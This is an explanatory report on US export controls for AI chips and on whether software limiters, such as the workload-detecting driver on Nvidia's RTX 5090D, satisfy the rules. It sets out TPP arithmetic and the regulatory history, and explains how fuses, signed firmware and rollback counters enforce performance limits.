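# Software-limited export versions of AI chips, and whether detecting AI workloads in the driver amounts to compliance

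## Why weaker versions of AI chips exist and what it means for one to comply

An export variant of an AI chip is a weaker version made for sale in a market under export controls. Chipmakers produce these variants because, since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export its most powerful computing chips to China. Nvidia has made several, and reduced the capability of some in the silicon itself. The GeForce RTX 5090D, a graphics card for the Chinese market, reportedly used the same chip as the RTX 5090 sold elsewhere, with software that slowed the card down when it detected AI work.

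### What a GPU does, and what sets its speed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia began in 1993 as a maker of graphics chips for PC games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Games need GPUs because the colours of millions of pixels must be calculated dozens of times a second, and most pixels can be calculated independently. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI.

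Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, suit the same hardware. A network consists mostly of stored numbers called weights. To process an input, the computer multiplies the input's values by the weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. A single layer that takes in 4,000 numbers and puts out 4,000 has 16 million weights, so each pass through it takes 16 million multiplications and about as many additions. Tensor cores are GPU units that do only this, multiplying tables of numbers and summing the results. According to Nvidia's description of the chip design behind the RTX 5090, the card has 680 of them, four in each of its 170 processor blocks. Games also use tensor cores for a feature called DLSS, which runs a neural network that generates most of the pixels on the screen with a fraction of the usual computation.

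A tensor core's speed depends on how precisely it has to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Engineers who simulate an aircraft wing often want 64 bits, because their rounding errors build up. A neural network works with much coarser numbers, because each of its outputs sums thousands of products whose small errors largely cancel. Developers usually publish models in 16-bit numbers (FP16, for "floating point"), and owners often compress the weights to eight or four bits before running the model.

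Halving the number of bits used to store each number halves the memory that a model occupies and the data that the chip must move. On the RTX 5090, the tensor cores also do four-bit work at twice the rate of eight-bit work. Nvidia's example is FLUX.dev, an image generator that needs over 23 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits and under 10 at four. The RTX 5090 does 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed, and has circuits for it only so that programs that use it run correctly. A chip's operations per second therefore mean little unless the size of the numbers is known, so the US rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the rate by the bit length.

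A chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads and writes its own memory, because numbers have to reach the tensor cores before the cores can work on them. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it can read its entire memory 56 times a second. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a model of the simplest design uses all its weights for every token. If such a model fills the card's memory, it can write at most 56 tokens a second for one user, however fast the tensor cores are. When the chip serves many users together, each read of the weights produces tokens for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. Still, a chip with slow tensor cores and fast memory can be good for running models that somebody else has trained.

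Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data. It matters most in training, the process that sets a model's weights, because developers of large models divide that work among thousands of chips, which must share their results at every step. An RTX 5090 exchanges data through a PCI Express slot, the standard socket for add-in cards, at about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, one twenty-eighth of its memory bandwidth. Data-centre chips have dedicated links that run many times faster. If a chipmaker slows those links, large training runs take longer, but a single chip working alone is as fast as before.

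### Fuses, firmware and drivers

A chipmaker can limit a finished chip's performance in a few places. One is a fuse, a one-time switch inside the chip that the factory sets to disable units or record which model the chip is. Chipmakers routinely disable units, and did so long before export controls. The full design behind the RTX 5090 has 192 processor blocks, but Nvidia sells the card with 170 enabled in every market. Large chips often leave production with a faulty block or two, so enabling a lower number on all of them lets the maker sell most of them as one product.

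Firmware is code that runs on the graphics card. The chipmaker normally signs it cryptographically, so the card rejects a version that anyone else has altered. The driver is software on the host computer that lets programs use the card. The owner installs it and can replace it or go back to an older version.

A limiter is firmware or driver code that keeps a chip's performance below what its hardware can do. Some limiters apply all the time. Others apply only to certain work and depend on workload detection, in which software uses the chip's activity to classify the running program as AI, cryptocurrency mining or a game.

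### The controls from 2022 to 2026

US export controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for certain high-performance chips bound for China. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave as the reason China's use of such chips in weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. On 17 October 2023 the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, kept the existing performance threshold and added one for performance density, roughly performance for a given area of chip, "designed to preempt future workarounds". It also exempted chips for consumer use, but required exporters to notify the government about a small number of high-end gaming chips.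 In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a data-centre chip it was already selling there, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement had no end date, according to a securities filing by Nvidia (2025). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but unweakened data-centre chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite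 US approval* reported. That was still the position in early December, although Jensen Huang, who had long argued for such sales, had by then returned as chief executive.

Chipmakers produce export variants mostly for the money. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put China's AI market at $50 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), and a chipmaker can alter an existing design much faster than it can produce a new one. Any numerical threshold therefore encourages chipmakers to offer a product just below it. This is risky because the government can change the rules. Nvidia had explicitly designed the H20 to comply with earlier curbs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025), but expected $5.5 billion in charges when the government tightened them. The same order also applied to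 AMD's MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

The January 2026 rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when the government published it, and it caps shipments to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. Export variants are still worth selling below the licensing thresholds and under the consumer exemption, where a seller doesn't need approval under this rule.

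China's government also has a say in whether these chips enter the mainland. Financial Express (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter when Nvidia stopped its shipments. It also put Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia has given no reason for the halt, so it is hard to say how much the US government, the Chinese government or Nvidia's own board influenced it.

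### Formal compliance and an effective limit

Suppose a country bans the import of cars that can go faster than 180 kilometres an hour, and a manufacturer has a car that reaches 250. It could fit a smaller engine, or keep the engine and add an electronic limiter that cuts in at 180. Both versions would pass a customs test on a track. But if the second car has a dashboard button that turns the limiter off, its owner can still reach 250 after the car has passed customs.

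That car has formal compliance, which for a chip means that the product as sold falls below the rule's thresholds, measured by the rule's own method. But the car lacks an effective limit, one that the owner cannot remove or work around without spending more money or effort than doing so is worth.

The last few words of that definition matter because few limits are absolute. The owner of the first car could have a garage install a bigger engine, but hardly anyone would, because it costs more than it is worth. If the limiter had no dashboard button and a specialist needed a week to disable it, a racing team would still have it done, though a commuter would not. The gap between buyers is wider with chips, because a software bypass costs a lot to develop once and very little to copy. If the engineering costs a million dollars, it isn't worth it for the owner of a single graphics card, but a company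 with 10,000 cards pays only $100 per card. A limiter that is effective against a gamer can therefore be useless against the buyers the controls target.

A limiter that relies on workload detection slows the chip only when indirect signs suggest that it is running an AI workload. The limiter can miss AI workloads or slow down other work that resembles them, and a user who knows which signs it checks can try to disguise an AI workload as something else.

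A chip can also stop complying while its limits remain just as effective. In April 2025 the H20 lost its right to enter China without a licence because the government had begun to take bandwidth into account, though the chip itself had not changed. Compliance depends on the rule in force on a given date, so it can change even when the effective limit, which depends on the product and its owner, stays the same.

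An exporter's compliance officer needs to know whether a shipment is lawful, and formal compliance is enough for that. An official who wants to keep computing power from a foreign military, the purpose that the Commerce Department gave in 2022, cares about what the chip will do in the buyer's hands a year later. Testing before export helps the compliance officer more than the official. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to check a sample of the chips, including their processing performance, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. The results still apply after the sale if the chip is limited by missing circuits, but if it is limited by software, they apply only to the firmware and driver that the laboratory used, and the owner may later use others.

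The RTX 5090D is the hard case because, as reported, its silicon is intact and only firmware and a driver that detects AI workloads keep it from matching the unrestricted card. Whether it formally complies is a legal question that depends on whether the rule counts what the silicon could do or what the product does on the day of sale. Whether the limit is effective depends on who controls the code, how reliably it can tell AI from other workloads, and how much a determined buyer would have to spend to get past it.

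## What the export rules count, and whether a software limit satisfies them

The Commerce Control List is the US government's catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Since October 2022, it has included an entry for powerful AI chips, 3A090. Whether the RTX 5090D formally complies depends on how exporters must measure a chip under that entry, and the method has changed since 2022.

### The 2022 test and the word "programmable"

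In the first version of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also reached a computing score of 4,800. The transfer rate included both directions and excluded traffic between the chip and its memory. The computing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that many AI developers then used for training, needed a licence because it scored 4,992 and transferred exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

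The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that transfer rate. Suppose a chip has twelve links of 50 gigabytes a second each, and its maker wants to sell it with eight working. If the maker permanently disables four links by blowing fuses, the chip has a rate of 400 and nobody can program it to reach 600. If the maker leaves all twelve links intact and ships a driver that ignores four, the owner can install a different driver. The chip is therefore still "programmable to have" 600 and needs a licence, even if it runs at 400 when sold.

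Signed firmware is harder to classify because the entry does not specify who must be able to do the programming. If a card rejects altered firmware, its owner cannot restore the missing links, but the chipmaker can because it holds the signing key. Read strictly, the clause covers any chip whose speed its maker could restore with an update. A chipmaker would answer that no customer can reprogram the product it sells.

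The bureau may have written the phrase with only field-programmable logic devices in mind. The entry also covers these chips, whose circuits the user configures after purchase, so they have no fixed transfer rate until someone programs them. One commenter on the rule raised this difficulty. But nothing in the entry limits the phrase to those devices. The phrase also comes before both conditions, so it can be read as applying to the computing score as well, although a lawyer could argue that it applies only to the transfer rate, which directly follows it.

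### Total processing performance and performance density

Chip companies complained that the bureau had not defined an "operation". A tensor core that multiplies two 8-bit numbers usually adds the product to a 32-bit running total, and the 2022 notes took an operation's bit length from its longest input or output. Read literally, that could turn 8-bit work into 32-bit work and quadruple a chip's score, although the bureau's own example counted it as 8 bits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the score with a formula:

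Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip. A chip that does 150 trillion 16-bit steps per second therefore has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 8-bit steps per second.

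If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. A chipmaker therefore gains nothing by slowing only 16-bit work on a chip that still does 8-bit work at full speed. The score also leaves out sparsity, which lets a chip skip multiplications by zero and which makers often advertise as doubling its speed.

The new entry contains no transfer rate. In a reply to a commenter in the same document, the bureau said it was keeping that parameter, but the rate remains only in a neighbouring entry for less powerful chips, which restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. The words "programmable to have", the only phrase in 3A090 that plainly dealt with a reversible limit, were removed along with the rate after about a year.

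In place of the transfer rate the bureau introduced a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon on which the circuits sit. Density matters because a buyer who cannot get one large chip may buy several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 can together do as much arithmetic as one chip at the 4,800 threshold. If each has a die of 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4, which is above the bureau's upper density limit of 5.92. The table below shows what an exporter needed for a sale to China under the 2023 rule.

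| TPP | Performance density | Chip designed or marketed for data centres | Any other chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence | notification |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence | nothing |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | notification | nothing |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | notification | nothing |

3A090 did not cover chips outside these rows, though other entries or bans on particular buyers could still apply. The February 2025 text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), kept the same thresholds and counting method.

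The method for measuring die area favours a chipmaker that disables part of a large chip. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to count the whole of a logic die, including its built-in memory, but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Switching off half the processor blocks therefore halves both the TPP and the performance density, because the area stays the same.

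The right-hand column matters most for gaming cards. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or above, the exporter has to notify the bureau, which then has 25 days to review the sale with other agencies and may require a licence. The same FAQ allows one ultimate consignee and one end user per notification, and distributors cannot be a party to it. Those terms might suit the sale of a few hundred cards to one known company, but they would make it hard to sell a card through ordinary shops. A maker of gaming cards therefore has a strong commercial reason to get below 4,800, even though the rule does not ban cards above it.

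### The arithmetic for seven chips

Nvidia advertises its recent gaming cards in "AI TOPS", trillions of AI operations a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the RTX 5090 has 3,352 and the RTX 5090D 2,375, a reduction of 29 per cent. These figures count 4-bit operations with sparsity. To get from them to TPP, an analyst halves the figure to remove sparsity and multiplies by four for the bit length, so the result is twice the advertised number:

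RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The 4,750 matches the TPP that Tom's Hardware reported for the card. Multiplying the RTX 5090's 16-bit rate, 419 trillion operations a second without sparsity, by 16 also gives 6,704.

Doubling a card's AI TOPS gives its TPP only if the AI TOPS figure counts 4-bit operations. Nvidia rates the older RTX 4090 at 1,321 AI TOPS, but that figure counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, so the card's TPP is four times as high, about 5,285. The RTX 5090D's AI TOPS figure is 80 per cent higher than the RTX 4090's, but its TPP is 10 per cent lower.

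The table applies the rule's formula to the main chips discussed here. The operation rates exclude sparsity and, like datasheets, already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the rate times the bit length. The H20's rate comes from press reports, and the RTX 4090D's is calculated from its tensor core count and clock speed.

| Chip | Operations a second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
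|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 16 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D | 294.2 | 16 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 | 750 | 6.3 |

The A800, Nvidia's first export variant of the A100, has the same computing performance but slower links. It complied in 2022 only because of its transfer rate. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, officials announcing the 2023 rule credited the new density test with catching the A800 and its successor, the H800. But the density test seems not to have been needed for the A800. Its total processing performance (TPP) was already above 4,800, so it lost its exemption once the bureau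 stopped counting the transfer rate.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, the level at which a density of 1.6 would be enough to make it a controlled chip. Between 1,600 and 2,400 the density limit is 3.2, and the H20 stays under that because it has few enabled arithmetic units for its very large die. The RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D are also within 2 per cent of the limit that applies to them. With margins this thin, a small change in how the bureau counts would move any of these chips across a limit.

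Both gaming variants have a density above 5.92. If Nvidia marketed the RTX 5090D for data centres, the card would need a licence even at a TPP of 4,750. The exemption therefore depends on both the limiter and how Nvidia designs and sells the card. A buyer who later fills a server rack with the cards doesn't change their classification, although other rules on end users and end uses may apply to the sale.

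### Does a driver limit lower a chip's TPP?

The bureau's technical notes contain two instructions that conflict when a maker limits a chip in software. An exporter must calculate MacTOPS at the "maximum value theoretically possible", but must then assume that this is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure" (evidently a misprint for "a manual or brochure", the 2022 wording). For most chips the two instructions give the same number, because makers usually advertise the theoretical peak. For the RTX 5090D they may give 6,704 and 4,750, respectively.

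The case for 6,704 rests on the hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that the RTX 5090D has the same processor count and clock speeds as the RTX 5090, so on paper its tensor cores can do the same work. A limiter slows certain programs, but a theoretical peak is by definition the speed a chip could reach if nothing held it back. On this view, the sentence about brochures is meant for exporters who did not make the chip and cannot measure it. It stops them from claiming less than the maker does, and is not meant to let a maker lower its own count by printing a smaller number.

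A lawyer for the chipmaker would point out that every published TPP already depends on firmware. The RTX 5090 reaches 419 trillion 16-bit operations a second because its 680 tensor cores each do 256 of them per clock cycle, at about 2.41 gigahertz. The firmware sets that clock speed, and graphics cards often run faster than the published figure when they are cool enough. The RTX 4090D would exceed a TPP of 4,800 if its clock ran 2 per cent above its official speed. If "theoretically possible" meant the fastest the silicon could ever run, nobody could calculate a TPP from a datasheet, and the notes are plainly written for people working from datasheets. Disabled blocks raise a similar problem, since no one counts the 22 that Nvidia has switched off in the RTX 5090.

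This is a good argument for a limit that always applies, but a weaker one for a limit that depends on workload detection. A lower clock speed slows every program, so it lowers the chip's peak in normal use. A limiter that acts only when it recognises AI work lets the tensor cores run at full speed in any program it does not recognise. The chip as sold may therefore still reach the higher rate on some workload, and a maximum has to include that workload. The chipmaker's best reply is the brochure sentence, under which the claimed figure is the rate, with no exception for chips that can exceed it.

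Another difficulty for the chipmaker is that the brochure sentence refers to the highest value claimed "for the integrated circuit", meaning the chip rather than the graphics card. If the RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D contain the same chip, Nvidia's highest claim for that chip is the 3,352 AI TOPS on the RTX 5090's specification sheet. Nvidia could answer that chips sold under different model names are different products, as when a maker sells one design with different numbers of blocks enabled. That answer is easy to accept when fuses have made the chips physically different, but when the difference is code, it relies on the disputed assumption that a software limit can make the same chip a different product.

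The history of the entry can support either side. In 2022 the bureau covered reversible limits with the phrase "programmable to have", and a year later it removed those words. A court might infer that it no longer meant to cover such limits. But the bureau removed the phrase together with the transfer rate, in a rewrite that it described as closing technical workarounds, and nothing in its explanation suggests that it wanted to allow software limits. It is at least as likely that nobody at the bureau was thinking about a limiter that detects AI.

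Based only on the rule's wording, the argument for counting a chip's full capability is strongest when the limiter works by detecting workloads. Even so, a sentence in the rule supports exporters who rely on Nvidia's published figure. The claim that the RTX 5090D formally complies is therefore defensible but not certain, and it would become doubtful if the bureau announced that it counts a chip's performance without the limiter.

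### What the bureau has said

The two sets of guidance that bear most directly on these notes leave the question open. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) does not explain "programmable", and the December 2023 FAQ discusses die area at length but does not mention software limits. A company can ask the bureau to classify a particular product or give an advisory opinion. The bureau generally has to protect confidential business information, so it could have ruled on the RTX 5090D without the public knowing.

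The bureau already accepts a designer's performance figures elsewhere in the rules, on conditions. Under the 2025 text of 3A090, a factory that makes or packages advanced chips must presume that each one is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome that presumption with a datasheet or other statement of TPP and performance density, but only from a designer that meets the bureau's criteria. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. That count includes inactive transistors, so firmware cannot lower it. Neither route settles how a designer should calculate the TPP of a chip that it has limited in software.

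In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security placed software keys, which give a user access to software or hardware, under the same controls as the thing they unlock (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). If a chipmaker sold a card with part of its performance locked and later offered customers in China a key to the rest, the bureau could argue that the key needed the same licence as the faster card. In explaining the change, however, the bureau mentioned access to hardware but not raising the speed of hardware the buyer already uses. The provision also does little to stop an owner who bypasses the limiter without a key from the maker.

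In the 2023 rule, a commenter also asked what counts as controlled technology for building a computer that exceeds the chip thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that even a simple step, such as inserting a card into a slot, can count as developing or producing one. By analogy, an official could reason that instructions for taking a limited chip past 4,800 are technology for producing a controlled chip. The government could use this argument against a company that sold an unlocking service across a border. The argument would be less useful against instructions posted openly online, because the export regulations generally do not cover published information.

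An exporter's compliance officer needs the maker's datasheet, the stated TPP and evidence of how the maker markets the card, since the bureau asks for these in a notification. An officer who wants more certainty than the datasheet gives can ask the bureau for a classification. The request should describe the limiter, because a ruling that didn't consider the software would be of little use if the classification later turned out to depend on it.

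### Bandwidth limits that a tensor-core limit does not touch

TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads its memory. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090 as a separate item, controlling stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. But the control does not cover memory packaged with a processor when processing is the package's main function. An AI chip with very fast memory could therefore still fall outside the entry if its TPP and performance density were low enough. The H20 was such a chip, with a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than twice that of the RTX 5090, and less than half the TPP of an A100.

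The April 2025 licence requirement for the H20, and for any chip that matched its bandwidth, closed that gap. Cutting the H20's tensor cores further would not have exempted it, because the new test did not measure them. To avoid the requirement, a chipmaker has to narrow the connection to memory, fit slower memory or cut the links between chips.

Nvidia's software limits the RTX 5090D gaming card's tensor cores but leaves its memory bandwidth at 1,792 gigabytes a second. That is well below the H20's, and the card also has far less interconnect bandwidth because it communicates through a PCI Express slot. But a chip can also need a licence for matching a combination of the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia's filing gives no formula for that combination, so a compliance officer cannot tell from the filing how close to the H20 a chip may come. If the government lowered the memory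 threshold far enough to cover the card, the limiter would not change whether it needed a licence.

The January 2026 rule uses both kinds of measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has about 20,900 and 6,000, just under both thresholds.

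These numbers determine how the bureau reviews an application, not who must apply. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 10,000 still needs a licence, and a gaming card with a TPP of 4,750 still needs none under 3A090. If the bureau decided that the RTX 5090D's true TPP was 6,704, the card would be far below the 2026 thresholds, but Nvidia would still have to notify the bureau of its sales or apply for a licence.

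The 2026 rule takes its definition of TPP from the existing notes, so it leaves the same uncertainty about software limits. Applicants must certify that their chips "operate below the performance criteria", which could include a chip limited by software. But an independent laboratory must also confirm the chips' "technical capabilities", which could mean what the chips can do without that limit. The rule is stricter about changes over time. Applicants must give the chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP and explain any change to the model's specifications since launch or earlier shipments. A maker that used new firmware to bring a chip rated above 21,000 below that threshold would therefore have to tell the bureau about the change.

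## Where a limit can be placed: silicon, firmware or driver

Whichever way the bureau counts, a limit works only while the layer that enforces it is unmodified. A program uses an Nvidia card by calling programming libraries. The libraries call a driver in the kernel (the core of the operating system), the driver passes the work to firmware on the card, and the firmware runs the silicon. A chipmaker can slow the card at any of these points, or leave it at full speed and forbid certain uses in the licence. The further a limit is from the silicon, the more control the owner has over it and the easier it is to copy a bypass to other cards.

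### Units disabled by fuse

The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia launched in China at the end of 2023, has its limit in the silicon. Nvidia cut it down because the RTX 4090 exceeded a TPP of 4,800, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU For China Tested*. The card has 114 processor blocks instead of the RTX 4090's 128, a cut of 10.9 per cent, which leaves 14,592 general-purpose cores instead of 16,384 and 456 tensor cores instead of 512. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* gives the cut as 12.8 per cent, which doesn't match the core counts. The official clock speeds are the same, but Nvidia lowered the power limit from 450 watts to 425, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*.

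Expreview, a hardware review site, tested one of the first RTX 4090D cards and found it 5 to 6 per cent slower than an RTX 4090 across sixteen games, as T0@st reported in *GALAX GeForce RTX 4090D Tested*. In Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, it was 10 per cent slower for small images, which is close to the share of cores it lacks, and the gap was narrower for larger images.

Nobody, including Nvidia, can undo this cut after the sale without opening the chip's package and reworking the circuits inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, excludes attacks that open the package because the dense layers make them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Anyone who succeeded would have to repeat the work on each card. Nvidia also cannot blow more fuses in cards it has already sold if the government lowers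 a threshold.

But a chip's speed is the number of working units multiplied by the clock, and Nvidia did not fix the clock in silicon. Mujtaba's *Overclocked NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090D GPU Matches The RTX 4090 FE* reports a test by the Hong Kong reviewer HKEPC of an ASUS RTX 4090D that let the user raise the power limit from 425 watts to 600. With higher clocks as well, the card gained 9.3 per cent in a graphics benchmark and finished ahead of Nvidia's own RTX 4090. Its clock reached 3,045 megahertz, 21 per cent above the official figure. If the tensor cores could sustain that clock, the card's TPP would be about 5,690, more than the RTX 4090's official 5,285, but they probably could not sustain it through days of AI work. An RTX 4090 can be overclocked too, and at equal clocks it stays 12 per cent ahead.

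How much performance an owner could recover depended on the card. TechPowerUp reported that Expreview gained only 3.7 per cent from a ZOTAC model with a 530-watt limit, and software stopped Expreview from raising the GALAX card's clock by more than 200 megahertz. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had not restricted the RTX 4090D's power limit, but The FPS Review's *Overclocked ASUS RTX 4090D Seen Surpassing Reference Edition RTX 4090* reported that most models did not allow overclocking. HKEPC's explanation accounts for much of this difference. Nvidia forbade card makers to sell the cards overclocked but, according to HKEPC as quoted by Tom's Hardware, did not restrict users. Owners could therefore exceed the limit where Nvidia had relied on firmware settings and its contracts with card makers. A regulator can rely on the number of enabled units but should expect some owners to exceed the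 official clock by a tenth or more.

A fuse that only records the chip's model has no effect on speed unless firmware or a driver reads it and acts on it. TechPowerUp wrote that after the mining limiter on the RTX 3060 failed in 2021, Nvidia reportedly prepared new chips with a different identifier for its drivers to recognise. That repair could reach only cards made afterwards. Compliance officers should ask whether a maker's fuse cuts off circuits or only records the model. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported Nvidia's 2022 statement that the A800 was below the threshold and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", but that assurance by itself doesn't establish which kind of fuse is meant.

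### Signed firmware and secure boot

Firmware runs on small processors inside the GPU and manages the rest of the chip, so it can slow the card no matter what programs the owner installs. To keep the owner from altering the firmware, the chipmaker signs every file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

Secure boot prevents an owner from skipping the signature check by replacing the code that performs it, because the chip starts from code that nobody can change. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the RTX 5090, a security processor starts as soon as the card has power and runs a program from read-only memory inside the chip. This program checks the signature on a first piece of firmware, which then checks and loads the main firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's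 *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. On Ampere, the generation of the A100, the sequence had more stages, and part of the checking code came from the firmware stored on the card, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*.

*FAARM* (2025), a study of Arm's Mali GPUs, describes firmware that loads without any cryptographic check, so an attacker who controls the computer's privileged software can replace it. A firmware limit on such a chip would be no stronger than one in the driver. The study proposes signing the firmware, checking it before each secure task and blocking old versions.

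On a chip with secure boot, whoever holds the signing key controls the firmware after the sale. For an Nvidia card, that is Nvidia. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, lists ways this protection can fail. Somebody may steal the signing key, a chipmaker employee may slip a back door into an official release, or, more ordinarily, an official release may contain a mistake that lets the owner get around the limit. Any of these failures can remove the limit from every card that accepts the resulting file, because others can copy it.

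In August 2023 two developers, working independently, released tools that let owners install almost any firmware image on almost any GeForce card, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023). Nvidia had been checking firmware signatures since its GeForce 900 series. On cards up to the RTX 20 series, owners could reportedly run images they had edited. On newer cards, up to the RTX 4090, they could only install official images meant for another company's version of the card, according to OSnews. An OSnews reader objected that the tools had not broken Nvidia's signing and did not load unsigned firmware. That objection matters less for export variants, because the image for the unrestricted card also carries a valid signature.

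Installing official RTX 4090 firmware on an RTX 4090D could not restore the fourteen missing blocks. On a card with intact silicon, the result would depend on whether the limit is in the firmware file or is set by an identity recorded in the chip's fuses. Tom's Hardware could not establish how the RTX 5090D's limit worked.

Some settings are easier to change than the firmware that reads them. The Linux kernel documentation describes a way to change a card's configuration without a firmware update, and the card keeps the new value after it restarts. The documentation's examples include memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. The strength of a limit stored as such a setting depends on who is allowed to change it, which the documentation doesn't specify.

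### Old firmware and the one-way counter

A signature proves who made a file, but an old file has a valid signature too. Suppose version 5 of a card's firmware has a bug that lets the owner bypass the limit, and version 6 fixes it. If the card still accepts version 5, the owner can install that version and bypass the limit.

Part of the firmware sits in a memory chip on the card, but Nvidia bundles the main firmware with the driver, which loads it onto the GPU when the GPU starts, as Gu and colleagues describe. The owner cannot alter that firmware without breaking its signature, but can choose which firmware to run by choosing which driver to install.

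The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, documentation for the company's automotive chips, describes one. Each firmware file carries a version number inside its signed part, and the chip stores a minimum version in fuses. The chip stops the boot if the file's version is below the minimum. Otherwise the boot continues, and the chip can blow another fuse to raise the minimum. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so files below the new minimum can never run on that chip again.

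The number of fuses limits how often a maker can retire old versions. One counter in the same documentation has 32 fuses for updates after sale, so its limit is 32. The counter can advance after sale only if the company that builds the chip into its product has set a separate fuse.

Nvidia documents similar protection for its data-centre chips. Petrie quotes the H100's product brief, which lists rollback protection and the ability to revoke a signing key. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that Hopper systems set up for secure AI and running firmware 1.8.0 or later do not support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Much less is public about gaming cards. Even for the H100, Gu and colleagues found the roles of the security processors largely undocumented, so an analyst should ask for evidence that a GeForce card has a rollback counter before relying on one.

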